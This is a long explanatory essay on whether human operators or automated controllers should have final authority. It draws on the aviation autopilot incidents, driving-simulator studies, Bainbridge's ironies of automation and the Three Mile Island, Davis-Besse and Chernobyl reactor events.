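A controller that nobody can overrule will complete a mistaken action, and false data can make a dangerous action look correct. The captain of the Qantas A330 was lucky to be at 37,000 feet when his sidestick stopped working for about two seconds. A false sensor reading also triggered the software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, although those pilots could switch it off. If a locked system made the same kind of error near the ground, a pilot who diagnosed it correctly still couldn't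 intervene.

Defenders of restrictions reply that designers should make a limit impossible to override only if it depends on quantities that sensors can measure reliably and independently, so that no single cause can spoil all the measurements at once. Three identical speed probes on an aircraft are not independent, because ice can block all three. Bank angle is a better candidate because motion sensors inside the aircraft can measure it without contact with the outside air. Small external vanes usually measure the angle of attack, but they can freeze or break, so a hard limit based on it needs a check from a different kind of instrument.

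Limiting what a pilot can command would prevent many of the worst errors, but the protection can be lost when it is most useful. Preventing a stall depends on the angle of attack or the airspeed, both of which are hard to measure when ice affects the sensors. Designers can remove the limit when the readings disagree, as Airbus does, but the pilot is then unprotected. In 2009, ice caused the speed readings on Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, to disagree over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the stall protection dropped out, and the crew stalled the aircraft and crashed. Kahn and colleagues report a concern after the accident that pilots depended on the automation and were losing the skills to fly without it.

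Designers can also keep a deliberate way to cancel the automatic action, like the switch on an F-16's control stick. This suits a trained pilot who may have better information than the computer, but it is riskier in a cabin full of passengers. Autoland has this weakness because the button that disconnects the autopilot still works.

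## The case that design and organisation decide the outcome

People who hold the third view think that earlier decisions by designers and managers cause most bad overrides. By the time a person and a controller conflict, designers have already determined what operators can see and what their controls will do, and managers have determined how much training and practice operators have had. On this view, supporters of human authority and supporters of restriction overlook these causes when they argue about who should win the conflict.

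On this view, a better alarm or a new training course can change both the rate of correct overrides and the rate of false ones (h and f in the earlier inequality). A new procedure likewise helped the second Qantas crew of 2008. Some accident inquiries have reasoned similarly, including the Kemeny Commission on Three Mile Island, which traced the operators' errors partly to their training, procedures and control room.

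### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants. She describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks". They also have to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argues that automation makes people worse at both.

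Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with few adjustments and have it settle quickly, while inexperienced operators overshoot and make it swing around the target. A skilled operator who has spent a long time only watching may have become an inexperienced one. If the process starts to swing after they take over, they cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault or their own corrections. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which demands more skill than routine control.

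Knowledge of the process fades as well, because people learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire.

Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs to know what the process is doing now. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automated controller has no time for this and must act on very little information.

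Watching the automation is no easier. Even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for a rare event beyond about half an hour. Some plants made operators keep a written log of readings, but people can copy down numbers without noticing what they mean. Alarms help, although somebody then has to notice when an alarm is broken. A controller can also hide a fault by compensating for its effects, as the autopilots did on the ATR-72 and the China Airlines 747 described earlier. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

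Operators of very reliable automation need more training than other operators, because their daily work gives them so little practice. Teaching them to follow procedures is not enough. No set of procedures covers every fault, and companies keep operators partly to handle the faults that procedures miss.

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast a failure develops and how easily the system can stop:

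- If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down.
- If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.
- If there is more time, operators can take over, provided they stay in practice by controlling the process by hand for part of each shift or by training on a simulator.

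She therefore agrees with supporters of restriction about the fastest failures, and with supporters of human authority about some slower ones if the company pays for the practice.

Bainbridge also describes an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She connects this with the importance of skill to people whose work has become boring but still carries great responsibility, and who have no chance to build the abilities it requires. She does not mention whether the overrides did any harm.

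Her paper is an argument, supported in places by other people's experiments. The half-hour limit on attention comes from laboratory studies, while the fear about later generations was a forecast. But her central claim leads to the testable prediction that the more a machine does, the worse people should perform when they have to take over from it.

### Out of the loop

A person is out of the loop when they have been watching a process instead of controlling it, and have lost track of it or lost the skill to run it. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, did some or all of the work. After the expert system failed, people who had left more of the task to it took longer to make decisions. They also had less situation awareness, meaning they knew less about what was happening and what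 it implied. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that people had stopped working through the problem themselves and were passively taking in the system's answers.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments, including this one, that compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. Tau runs from +1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite rankings, and 0 means no relation.

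| Outcome | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally improved results while it worked and worsened them when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. The figures for awareness and workload are close to the threshold of statistical significance. All four figures measure how consistently the outcomes changed, not by how much, so a correlation of −0.34 could reflect either a slight delay or a serious loss of control.

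The effect looked much stronger in comparisons between automation that only gathers and analyses information and automation that also chooses what to do. In a hospital, the first kind might suggest a diagnosis, while the second would also select the treatment. The correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90 in these comparisons, but that figure comes from only two experiments, both with students. If the result holds more widely, it would give designers a useful rule, which is to keep the operator involved in choosing actions.

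Other laboratory results do not fit the pattern. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had 30 people perform a simulated control task in which the automation failed several times. More automation improved routine performance, as expected, but had almost no relation to how well people performed after a failure. It was also associated with better situation awareness.

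A more serious objection is that 14 of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, looked separately at the other four, whose participants included air traffic controllers and airline pilots, and added their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. Across these five experiments, the expected pattern largely disappeared. More automation made no difference to the nuclear operators' routine performance and improved their situation awareness. However, only the experiment with air traffic controllers has a result for manual performance after a failure. It found no effect, but one experiment is weak evidence that experts are unaffected.

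Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the prediction directly in a nuclear simulator, with expert operators and realistic tasks, and did not find the degree of automation (DOA) trade-off. Several researchers from the 2014 team, including Wickens and Onnasch, argued in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study did not properly test their claim.

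The evidence for the lumberjack effect is therefore reasonable for novices in laboratories and weak for licensed professionals. That difference might support Bainbridge, since nuclear operators regularly rehearse failures in simulators, as she recommended. But professionals also differ from students in experience, selection and knowledge of the plant, and these experiments cannot show which of these differences protects them.

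### When the person and the machine push against each other

An override can be partial, because on many vehicles the person and the controller can move the same surface or wheel at the same time. When the person pushes against the controller, the result depends on how hard each pushes and on how the designers programmed the controller to respond. An Interflug flight in 1991 shows the danger when a pilot expects a different response.

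On 11 February that year, an Airbus A310 of the East German airline was approaching Moscow on autopilot with 109 people on board. When the plane was at 1,550 feet, an air traffic controller told the crew to abandon the landing because the runway was occupied. The pilots pressed the go-around buttons, and the autopilot began a climb.

Forty-one seconds later, the captain felt the nose was too high. He pushed the control column forward, believing this would disconnect the autopilot, but the autopilot stayed on. His push moved the elevators to lower the nose. The autopilot responded by trimming the horizontal stabiliser, the larger tail surface to which the elevators are attached, to raise the nose.

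After the aircraft reached its selected altitude, the continued force on the column disconnected the autopilot, and the pilots did not notice. They now had the manual control the captain had wanted, but the stabiliser was set to raise the nose and the engines were at take-off thrust. The aircraft climbed almost vertically to 5,580 feet, lost speed and stalled. It dived to 1,487 feet, climbed again and stalled at 5,787 feet. After another dive, it climbed to 7,355 feet and stalled a third time, and a fourth stall followed.

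The pilots regained control after about six minutes, when they reduced thrust and changed the trim without meaning to. Everyone on board was strapped in, and nobody was hurt.

German investigators found no technical fault. They concluded that the pilots did not understand how the autopilot worked during a go-around and did not know they had to press a button to disconnect it. They also criticised the crew for missing warnings and coordinating poorly. Both pilots had done most of their flying on the Ilyushin Il-18, an older turboprop, and only 730 of the captain's 6,399 hours were on the A310.

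Better training might well have prevented the incident, but the design also made a natural reaction dangerous. A pilot who thinks the nose is too high will push forward, and on this aircraft pushing forward led to a steep climb.

In April 1994 the first officer of a China Airlines A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally selected go-around mode. He pushed the control column forward to continue the landing while the autopilot trimmed the stabiliser to raise the nose. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

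Airbus had developed a modification that made the autopilot disconnect if a pilot pushed hard on the column during a go-around, but the airline had not yet installed it on that aircraft. Regulators made the change mandatory after the crash. Pilots also need a clear signal when the autopilot disconnects, because it can do so silently and only partially, as it did on Aeroflot Flight 593 that same year.

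These two accidents are good evidence that the design contributed. Crews from different countries and airlines met the same conflict on closely related aircraft, and engineers could remove the conflict without changing the pilots. The accidents do not show how much the design contributed compared with training, because nobody knows how many other crews met the conflict and pressed the right button.

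### Shared steering or a complete handover

Car designers must also choose how a controller responds when a person pushes against it. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the steering wheel continuously, so the driver can feel and correct the automation's steering. In traded control, only one of them steers at a time, and a firm push by the driver switches the automation off. Shared control should keep drivers engaged because they never stop steering.

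*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. The 24 participants were students and researchers at the university, aged 23 to 36. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and could steer with a motorised wheel, but had no pedals. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-way country road, overtaking slower traffic while other vehicles approached.

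Each participant drove once without automation and then four times with each kind of control. On every automated drive, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect the motorcycle. The car would hit the motorcyclist unless the participant intervened.

| Measure | Complete handover compared with shared steering |
|---|---|
| Reaction time after the silent failure | Longer by 1.33 standard deviations |
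| Smallest time margin before a collision | Shorter by 0.35 standard deviations |
| Greatest force on the steering wheel | Higher by 0.57 standard deviations |
| Number of interventions | Lower by 1.37 standard deviations |

Shared steering did better than traded control on both reaction time and safety margin, but the evidence is weaker for the safety margin, which matters more. George and colleagues tested eight measures of driving behaviour, and a standard correction for testing so many would remove the statistical significance of the difference in margins. The difference in reaction times is large, but they were measured somewhat differently for the two systems. The researchers timed shared steering until the driver and the automation began to push against each other, and traded control until the driver took over. A driver who is already steering may register a reaction sooner without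 having noticed the motorcyclist any earlier.

The participants also expected failures. The researchers warned them that the automation might cause collisions, and it failed on every automated drive. Those drives lasted about 14 minutes in total. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a driver whose car has behaved perfectly for months. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier research on such systems as mixed, so that research does not settle the question either. Some studies reported a poor level of mental workload, and others reported a level similar to manual driving.

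George and colleagues call their results preliminary. They used simple versions of both systems, without the audible warnings or takeover requests that a real car might have. In every failure they staged, the driver was right and the automation was wrong, so the experiment measured part of the benefit of letting drivers intervene but none of the harm from false overrides. With shared steering, the automation keeps steering when the driver intervenes, which may soften a driver's mistake but may also weaken a correct override.

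Asking users how much control they felt may be a poor way to judge a system. Participants tended to report more control on drives in which they had reacted later. The researchers are unsure why, but suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in control.

### Who gets the blame

If a system's design contributes to a bad override, it may be unfair to blame only the operator. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that this happens often, and she calls the person blamed a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human absorbs the blame despite having little real control, which protects the system and the company behind it.

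Elish based her argument on case histories, including Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, so it cannot show how common the pattern is. Experiments give it some support. George and colleagues cite research by Beckers and others (2022) that found people blame drivers of partly automated cars for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided. In the Delft simulator, participants rated their own responsibility fairly highly with both kinds of steering. Some felt less responsible when the automation forced the wheel against them or when they were not steering at all, but the researchers suggest that telling people beforehand that they are responsible may be enough for them to accept it.

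Blame can extend beyond the person closest to an accident. After the 737 MAX crashes, much of it eventually fell on Boeing. Elish's argument also leaves open how much control operators should have. Billings wanted pilots to have authority that matched their responsibility. A company could also match the two by accepting responsibility for whatever its operators cannot control.

### Whether the view excuses everyone

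Critics complain that this view excuses everyone, because some decision about design or management lies behind almost any mistake. The designer can in turn blame the budget, and the manager the regulator. A theory that can explain every accident afterwards may not predict anything.

Defenders of this view can answer that it is testable. If design matters most, different people using the same equipment should make similar mistakes. If an airline logged every override on one type of aircraft and found that a few pilots made nearly all the mistaken ones, that would suggest choosing and supervising pilots more carefully before redesigning the cockpit. And if crews fought the autopilot just as often after the modification that followed the Nagoya crash, the old design could not have been the main cause.

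Bainbridge's part of the argument could also be wrong. She implies that operators who regularly control a process by hand will handle a failure better than equally experienced colleagues who only watch. If a large simulator study found no difference between them, companies would have little reason to pay for manual practice. The results from nuclear operators are the hardest to reconcile with her claim so far, although they may only show that good training works.

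The claim about organisations is harder to test because records of what designers and managers got wrong are scarce. Bainbridge noted in 1983 that people who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish them, partly because the figures were difficult to interpret. An accident file usually contains a detailed account of what the operator did in the last few minutes, but it may contain much less about a design decision made years earlier, so a simple count of causes will tend to overstate the operator's share.

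Even if design and organisation decide the outcome, designers must still choose whether the operator or the automation has final control. Airbus had to decide what the autopilot would do when a pilot pushed against it during a go-around. In the original design the autopilot opposed the pilot's input, and Airbus later modified it so that the pilot could override it.

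## Whether departing from procedure is what does the harm

If accidents that follow an operator's override of a controller usually happen because the operator broke the rules, companies should drill people to follow procedures and make departures harder. But if operators often do harm while following their training, or prevent it by departing from procedure, pressure to comply could cause some accidents as well as prevent others.

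Reactor accidents are a good test case because operators work from written emergency procedures and plant computers record when pumps start and valves close. If departing from procedure does the harm, we would expect crews that caused damage to have departed from it, and most departures to have led to damage.

### How the plants stay cool

Three of the events below took place at pressurised water reactors made by the American manufacturer Babcock & Wilcox. In these plants, pumps push water through the hot core under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. The water then passes through steam generators, where its heat turns a separate supply of water, called feedwater, into steam for the turbine. The core keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, so the steam generators still need feedwater, and auxiliary pumps supply it if the main feedwater pumps fail. A tank called the pressuriser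 holds water with a cushion of steam on top, which keeps the pressure around the core steady. If the pressure climbs too high, a relief valve at the top of the tank opens. If that valve sticks open, operators can shut a separate block valve. If the core's circuit loses water, high-pressure injection pumps add more.

### A trained rule at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its feedwater. Pressure rose, and the relief valve opened but then failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The reactor kept losing water for more than two hours.

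High-pressure injection started automatically, as it should have, but the operators saw the water level in the pressuriser rising and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. For long periods that day the pumps delivered too little water or none, and much of the core was uncovered and severely damaged. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left injection running, even with the relief valve stuck open.

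This was a false override, and the Commission expected it to cost at least a billion dollars. It is much less clear that it departed from procedure. Instructors had taught the operators never to let the pressuriser fill with water, a condition they called "going solid". A full pressuriser has no cushion of steam, so a small change in temperature or in the amount of water can make the pressure jump.

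The rule works as long as the level in the pressuriser reflects the amount of water in the whole circuit. It fails when the leak is at the top of the pressuriser. Steam escapes there, the pressure drops, and water elsewhere in the circuit begins to boil. The bubbles push water up into the pressuriser, so the gauge reading rises while the reactor is losing water.

Derivan writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that an operator who broke the rule would fail Babcock & Wilcox's certification exam. He thinks the company understood leaks from the water-filled parts of the circuit but had never correctly analysed a leak from the steam space. He compares the operators to drivers who are wrongly rewarded in a simulator for steering away from a skid, then do the same on real ice, crash, and get the blame.

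The Kemeny Commission agreed that the operators' actions turned a minor incident into a serious accident. It nevertheless rejected the conclusion of other investigations that operator error was the fundamental cause, and the Commission gave four main reasons:

- The operators' training may have been adequate for normal running but had not prepared them for a serious accident.
- The procedures that applied were confusing, and an operator could read them as calling for the wrong action.
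- Lessons from earlier incidents had not reached the operators as clear instructions.
- More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with no way to silence the unimportant ones. Operators could read the pressure and the temperature, but no display warned them that the combination meant the water was turning to steam.

Given all this, the Commission thought an accident of this kind was "eventually inevitable". Three Mile Island is strong evidence against the idea that harm comes mainly from departing from procedure, because instructors had drilled the operators to take the action that did the damage. The operators did not follow every instruction perfectly, since they missed other signs that the valve was open, and a clearer reading of the procedures may have been possible.

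### The same mistake at Davis-Besse in 1977

Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had gone through almost the same sequence. The relief valve stuck open, the pressure fell and the pressuriser level rose. The crew stopped the injection, and Derivan, the shift supervisor, writes that none of the five licensed operators objected. After about 20 minutes, the crew realised what had happened and shut the block valve.

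| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor power beforehand | 9% | Close to full power |
| Response to the rising pressuriser level | Stopped injection | Cut injection by more than 90% |
| Time the leak lasted | About 20 minutes | More than two hours |
| Result | No serious consequences | Severe core damage |

The better outcome at Davis-Besse doesn't prove that its crew was better. The reactor had been running at 9% power, so it gave off much less heat after shutdown than it would have at full power, and the crew had more time to find the leak. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer later wrote that at full power the same event would quite possibly, "perhaps probably", have uncovered the core. Nobody knows whether the Davis-Besse crew would have found the leak in time at full power, or whether the Three Mile Island crew would have recovered if they had had longer.

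Derivan also admits that even after his crew understood why the level was so high, the rule still made them reluctant to restart injection while it stayed high. Closing the block valve solved the problem without forcing them to break the rule.

About a dozen operators at two plants made the same choice, which suggests a common cause in their training. Derivan has a personal interest in this explanation because he took part in the mistake, but an internal Babcock & Wilcox memo supports it. In November 1977 an engineer named Kelly raised concerns about what the Davis-Besse operators had done. A colleague named Walters replied that they had responded correctly, considering their training. Walters also assumed that pressure and pressuriser level would rise and fall together during a leak, although they had moved in opposite directions at Davis-Besse seven weeks earlier.

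Derivan also suspects that the official investigators knew the manufacturer had misunderstood its own reactors and kept quiet because of a coming lawsuit. He offers no direct evidence for this. The Kemeny Commission did report that the lack of understanding extended to the NRC, the utility and its suppliers, although it did not single out steam-space leaks, as Derivan thinks it should have.

Several people had spotted the danger before 1979. Thirteen months before the accident, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer urged his company to send operators clear instructions. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, raised related concerns. None of these warnings produced new instructions, so the operators at Three Mile Island were relying on procedures from organisations that had been warned about the problem.

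### The wrong buttons at Davis-Besse in 1985

At 1:35 a.m. on 9 June 1985, Davis-Besse was running at 90% power when one of its two main feedwater pumps stopped. The reactor shut down automatically 30 seconds later. A false signal then closed the main steam valves, cutting off the steam that drove the other pump. Within about five minutes, the water in the steam generators was falling towards the level at which the auxiliary pumps would start by themselves.

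According to the NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985), one operator had learned to start by hand any safety system that was about to start automatically, because an earlier start would save water. He then got the shift supervisor's permission, went to a panel behind the main console, and pressed the top pair of buttons, for low steam pressure, instead of the fourth pair, for low water level.

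Low pressure in a steam generator can mean that its steam pipe has broken, so the controller responds by shutting off feedwater to that generator. The operator had signalled broken pipes on both generators at once, so the controller shut off feedwater to both.

According to the plant's log, the automatic start signal for one half of the system came four seconds before he pressed the buttons, and the signal for the other half came five seconds afterwards. Even if he had pressed the right buttons, he would only have started half of the system five seconds early. This supports restricting override in one situation, when a controller is about to do the right thing, because a person who tries to act first adds a chance of error for very little benefit. The NRC still regarded early manual starts as normally cautious and proper.

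The panel made the slip easy. It had two columns of five similar buttons at knee height, with unclear labels. In January 1985 the plant's owner, Toledo Edison, had told the NRC that these buttons were among the main items that needed redesign, and it planned to change them by late 1986. Under the new layout it was considering, the same slip would have cut off only one steam generator.

The shift supervisor corrected the mistake within about a minute. The NRC concluded that the mistake would have had no significant effect if the equipment had worked. But the two valves that had closed would not reopen, probably because technicians had set the switches on the valve motors incorrectly. Both auxiliary pumps had also run too fast and shut down.

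These were equipment faults, but the operator's slip may have exposed both. It closed the valves and switched the pumps to steam from longer pipes. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 85-50* (1985) gives the owner's explanation that the pumps failed because steam condensed in those pipes. If so, pressing the wrong buttons contributed to the loss of the pumps as well as the valves.

### A recovery outside the control room

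By 1:44 a.m. the plant had no feedwater, and the operators had tried everything they could do from the control room, so staff had to go to the equipment. Two of them ran down the stairs to the auxiliary pumps, breaking a company rule against running. Two others opened the stuck valves by hand, which took about three and a half minutes.

The assistant shift supervisor had been reading the emergency procedure aloud. He turned to the section for a loss of cooling, then left the book to find out why the auxiliary system had failed. He decided to use a small electric pump that the plant normally needed only for startup. The company had disconnected it in January because a burst in its pipes could have threatened the auxiliary pumps nearby. To reconnect it, he had to open four valves and fit a set of fuses at four places in the plant. Colleagues had taken 15 to 20 minutes to walk through the job,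 but he did it in about four minutes.

Water from this pump reached one steam generator at about 1:51. The shift technical advisor, a post plants added after Three Mile Island, arrived in the control room at about the same time. The two staff members at the auxiliary pumps struggled to restart them until a more experienced colleague opened the steam valves with a wrench. Both pumps were delivering water by 1:55, and the plant was stable by 2 a.m. The NRC counted 12 equipment malfunctions in half an hour.

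### The back-up cooling that nobody started

Davis-Besse also had a last resort, known as feed-and-bleed, in which operators pump water directly into the core's circuit and let hot water and steam out through the relief valve. This keeps the core cool without the steam generators, but it releases radioactive water into the containment building and would have closed the plant for days. The emergency procedure required it once both steam generators were dry and no feedwater was available.

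The steam generators met the procedure's definition of dry at 1:48:51. The shift supervisor did not start feed-and-bleed, although another operator had suggested it twice. The operations superintendent had also told him by telephone to prepare for it if an auxiliary pump was not working within a minute. The supervisor waited because he expected his staff to restore the feedwater, which they did less than three minutes after the steam generators had dried out.

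This departed from procedure, but he apparently did not know it. He told the investigators that feed-and-bleed was "a pretty drastic step" and that he had wanted to wait until the procedure required it, which by then it already did. One sign of a dry steam generator was a water level below 8 inches, which nobody could read accurately on a gauge that ran from 0 to 250 inches. The other was pressure that was below 960 psi and falling, but the control room had no chart of pressure over time. A computer display could have shown both trends, but it was out of order.

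The delay did no harm, but that does not prove that waiting was wise. Managers and operators believed they had about 30 minutes before the core would begin to uncover, and one analysis put the figure at about 37 minutes if nobody acted. In the NRC's *Issue 122*, staff noted that restarting the auxiliary pumps might well have taken too long, in which case the core would have depended on the start-up pump or on feed-and-bleed. They also judged that the crew had performed very well apart from the button error.

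The NRC expected operators at other plants to hesitate for the same reasons. Its training manual chapter *Davis-Besse Loss of All Feedwater* (2008) requires trainees to explain why a supervisor may be reluctant to use feed-and-bleed.

Few actions that night both departed from procedure and did harm. The most damaging human action was an operator's slip in carrying out a trained response. The assistant shift supervisor helped save the plant after he put down the procedure book. A supervisor who thought he was following procedure made the one departure that could have been disastrous.

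The investigators concluded that detailed procedures are not practical for events beyond what a plant's designers planned for, and that operators' understanding of the plant matters more. They found that the emergency procedures introduced after 1979 had helped the crew, but that training in how the plant behaves in such events had helped more.

### Chernobyl and its changing explanation

Chernobyl looks like the clearest case of harm from breaking the rules. On 26 April 1986, operators at the Soviet plant were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. The reactor exploded seconds after an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button.

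That August, the Soviet scientist Valery Legasov presented his government's account to experts in Vienna. He acknowledged weaknesses in the reactor's design, but told reporters that the designer's only guilt was failing to foresee "the awkward and silly acts of the operators" (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based its first report on his account. In it, the group held that only flagrant violations of the safety rules could have turned the design flaws into a disaster, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

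Six years later the group revised its findings in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7. It stood by its general conclusions about the causes. But according to the IAEA's summary, new Soviet studies of the physics led it to shift the emphasis from the operators' actions to the faulty design of the control rods and safety systems. It also criticised how the Soviet nuclear industry regulated and managed safety.

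One of the broken rules shows why the shift matters. Control rods absorb neutrons and so slow the nuclear reaction. Operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue with the equivalent of fewer than 26 rods in the core, and had to shut the reactor down below 15. The Soviet authorities had added these limits after an accident near Leningrad in 1975.

According to an account from the operators' side in Nuclear Engineering International, staff at Chernobyl and similar plants believed the limits were there to help them keep power evenly spread through the core. The documents did not mention a far more serious danger. Each rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons, and graphite helps the reaction along. If most rods were fully raised, an emergency shutdown, which pushed them all in at once, could briefly increase the power before reducing it.

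The Chernobyl operators ran the reactor below the 15-rod limit. Obeying the rule would have meant shutting down and abandoning the test, which would probably have prevented the explosion. In that respect Chernobyl supports the idea that departing from procedure does harm, and INSAG-7 does not change that. But the operators could not weigh a danger nobody had told them about, and people are more likely to depart from a rule when they believe it only keeps the plant running smoothly.

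Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer in charge of the test, thought that INSAG-7 still blamed the operators too much. In Nuclear Engineering International he argued that the reactor could also have exploded after a steam pipe burst, an accident its designers were supposed to have allowed for. He was not a neutral witness, because a Soviet court had sent him to prison for his part in the disaster. If he was right about the physics, following the rules would have prevented the explosion that night, but the reactor could still have exploded in a different accident.

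The revision is also a reason to be cautious about accident statistics. Someone counting accidents by cause would have attributed Chernobyl to violations in 1986 and might have attributed it to design in 1992, even though nothing about the operators' actions had changed.

### When following the text is not enough

Simulators avoid some of these problems, because researchers can give several crews the same emergency and know exactly what has gone wrong. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis did this for the NRC in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (1994), to find out whether operators only need to read and carry out each step of the emergency procedures or also have to diagnose the problem and plan a response themselves.

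Two power companies each volunteered a plant, and up to 11 crews from each plant worked through two emergencies on its training simulator. The crews included both operators working regular shifts and other plant staff. The researchers filmed the crews and analysed 38 runs for actions that no step in the procedures had called for.

In one emergency, water from the reactor leaked into a cooling system built for much lower pressure. The leak then burst a pipe in a neighbouring building at the first plant and spread to another cooling system at the second. The other emergency combined a loss of feedwater with a leaking relief valve, much as at Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse. Only one plant's crews could restore the feedwater.

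The procedures fell short in several ways:

- One step told crews to find and isolate a leak but left them to work out how.
- A procedure for the leak existed at one plant, but crews who followed the written chain of steps could not always reach it.
- In all four versions, crews had to work out whether a change in the plant came from something they or the automatic systems had done, or from a fault.
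- Some crews realised that the procedures were leading them round in a loop and had to find another route.
- A caution allowed crews to start a safety system if conditions "degraded". Starting it would help with the leaking valve but could delay the return of feedwater, so crews had to weigh one danger against the other.
- After restoring feedwater, crews had to return to an earlier procedure, and some of its steps would have undone the recovery.

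The last of these is the clearest evidence that following the text can do harm. A crew that carried out every step would have lost its cooling again, but most crews saw that the steps no longer fitted the situation and skipped them. A background document for the procedures had described the problem in advance and left it to the operators' judgement, so these crews departed from the wording of the procedures but acted as intended.

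Judgement also failed at times. Two crews decided not to start a safety system because they thought their own cooling explained the plant's symptoms, when the relief valve was actually leaking. Most of the crews who faced the caution about degrading conditions did not realise they had a choice, and let the plant get worse until they reached a point with more explicit instructions. In every version, at least one crew, or roughly 10%, had difficulty finding and dealing with the problem.

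Roth and colleagues chose these emergencies because they were difficult, so the study shows that procedures have gaps but not how often real crews meet them. It also had no comparison group told to follow the text literally. Most crews kept working through the procedures while they investigated, using their own reasoning to fill gaps, and nothing in the study suggests they would have done better without the procedures.

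### Two ways to fail

In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2003) contrasts two views of what it means to apply a procedure. One is that safety comes from following the rule by rote. The other is that applying a rule takes thought, because somebody has to decide whether it fits the situation.

Operators can fail by following a procedure that doesn't fit the situation, or by adapting it and getting the adaptation wrong. Dekker calls this a double bind, because an operator who tries harder to avoid one failure becomes more exposed to the other. A company will see more misapplied procedures if it punishes every departure, and more failed adaptations if it praises initiative.

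The reactor cases include both mistakes in following procedure and mistakes in departing from it. At Three Mile Island, the operators kept to a rule about the pressuriser when it no longer fit the plant's behaviour. The two simulator crews who blamed their own cooling for the symptoms of a leak adapted reasonably, but based on a wrong diagnosis. Chernobyl's operators continued a test in conditions that the rules prohibited.

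Dekker recommends that organisations study the gap between their procedures and what people do, and help operators get better at judging when to adapt, instead of just demanding compliance. A sceptic can object that this is little help to an operator who has to decide on the spot. Often only the outcome shows whether the mistake would have been to adapt or to follow the procedure. If the pumps at Davis-Besse had stayed broken for another half an hour, the supervisor's decision to wait would now look like an adaptation that failed.

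The objection is fair, but the cases suggest some warning signs that an instructor could teach. In both stuck-valve events, pressure and water level moved in opposite directions, although the operators' training had led them to expect the two to move together. In the simulator, one set of steps would have reversed something that had just worked, and another led crews back to where they had started. An operator can't tell from these signs what to do instead, but each is a reason to doubt that the procedure fits.

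### What would settle the question

Accident reports miss most departures from procedure that ended well, just as they miss most good overrides. They also leave out the many emergencies in which a crew followed the written procedure and nothing else went wrong. NHS England (2015) makes a similar point about safety in general, arguing that people who study only adverse events will not learn how everyday actions keep a system safe. It recommends also examining frequent events and what goes right.

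The available figures rest on very little data. To estimate how often operators would wrongly cut off auxiliary feedwater, NRC staff had one error at Davis-Besse in about five real demands over eight years. That suggested a rate of 20%, and they assumed 5% for most other plants. Even the detailed record of Three Mile Island exists partly by luck, because much of it came from a data recorder that Babcock & Wilcox had installed temporarily for the plant's startup and never removed.

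A useful dataset would cover every emergency at a group of plants, including minor ones. For each, it would record whether the procedure fitted the situation, whether the crew followed it and what happened. Reviewers would have to judge the fit without knowing the outcome, or they would tend to call a procedure unsuitable whenever a departure had worked. Engineers could then replay each departure on a simulator, much as Waymo did with its drivers' interventions.

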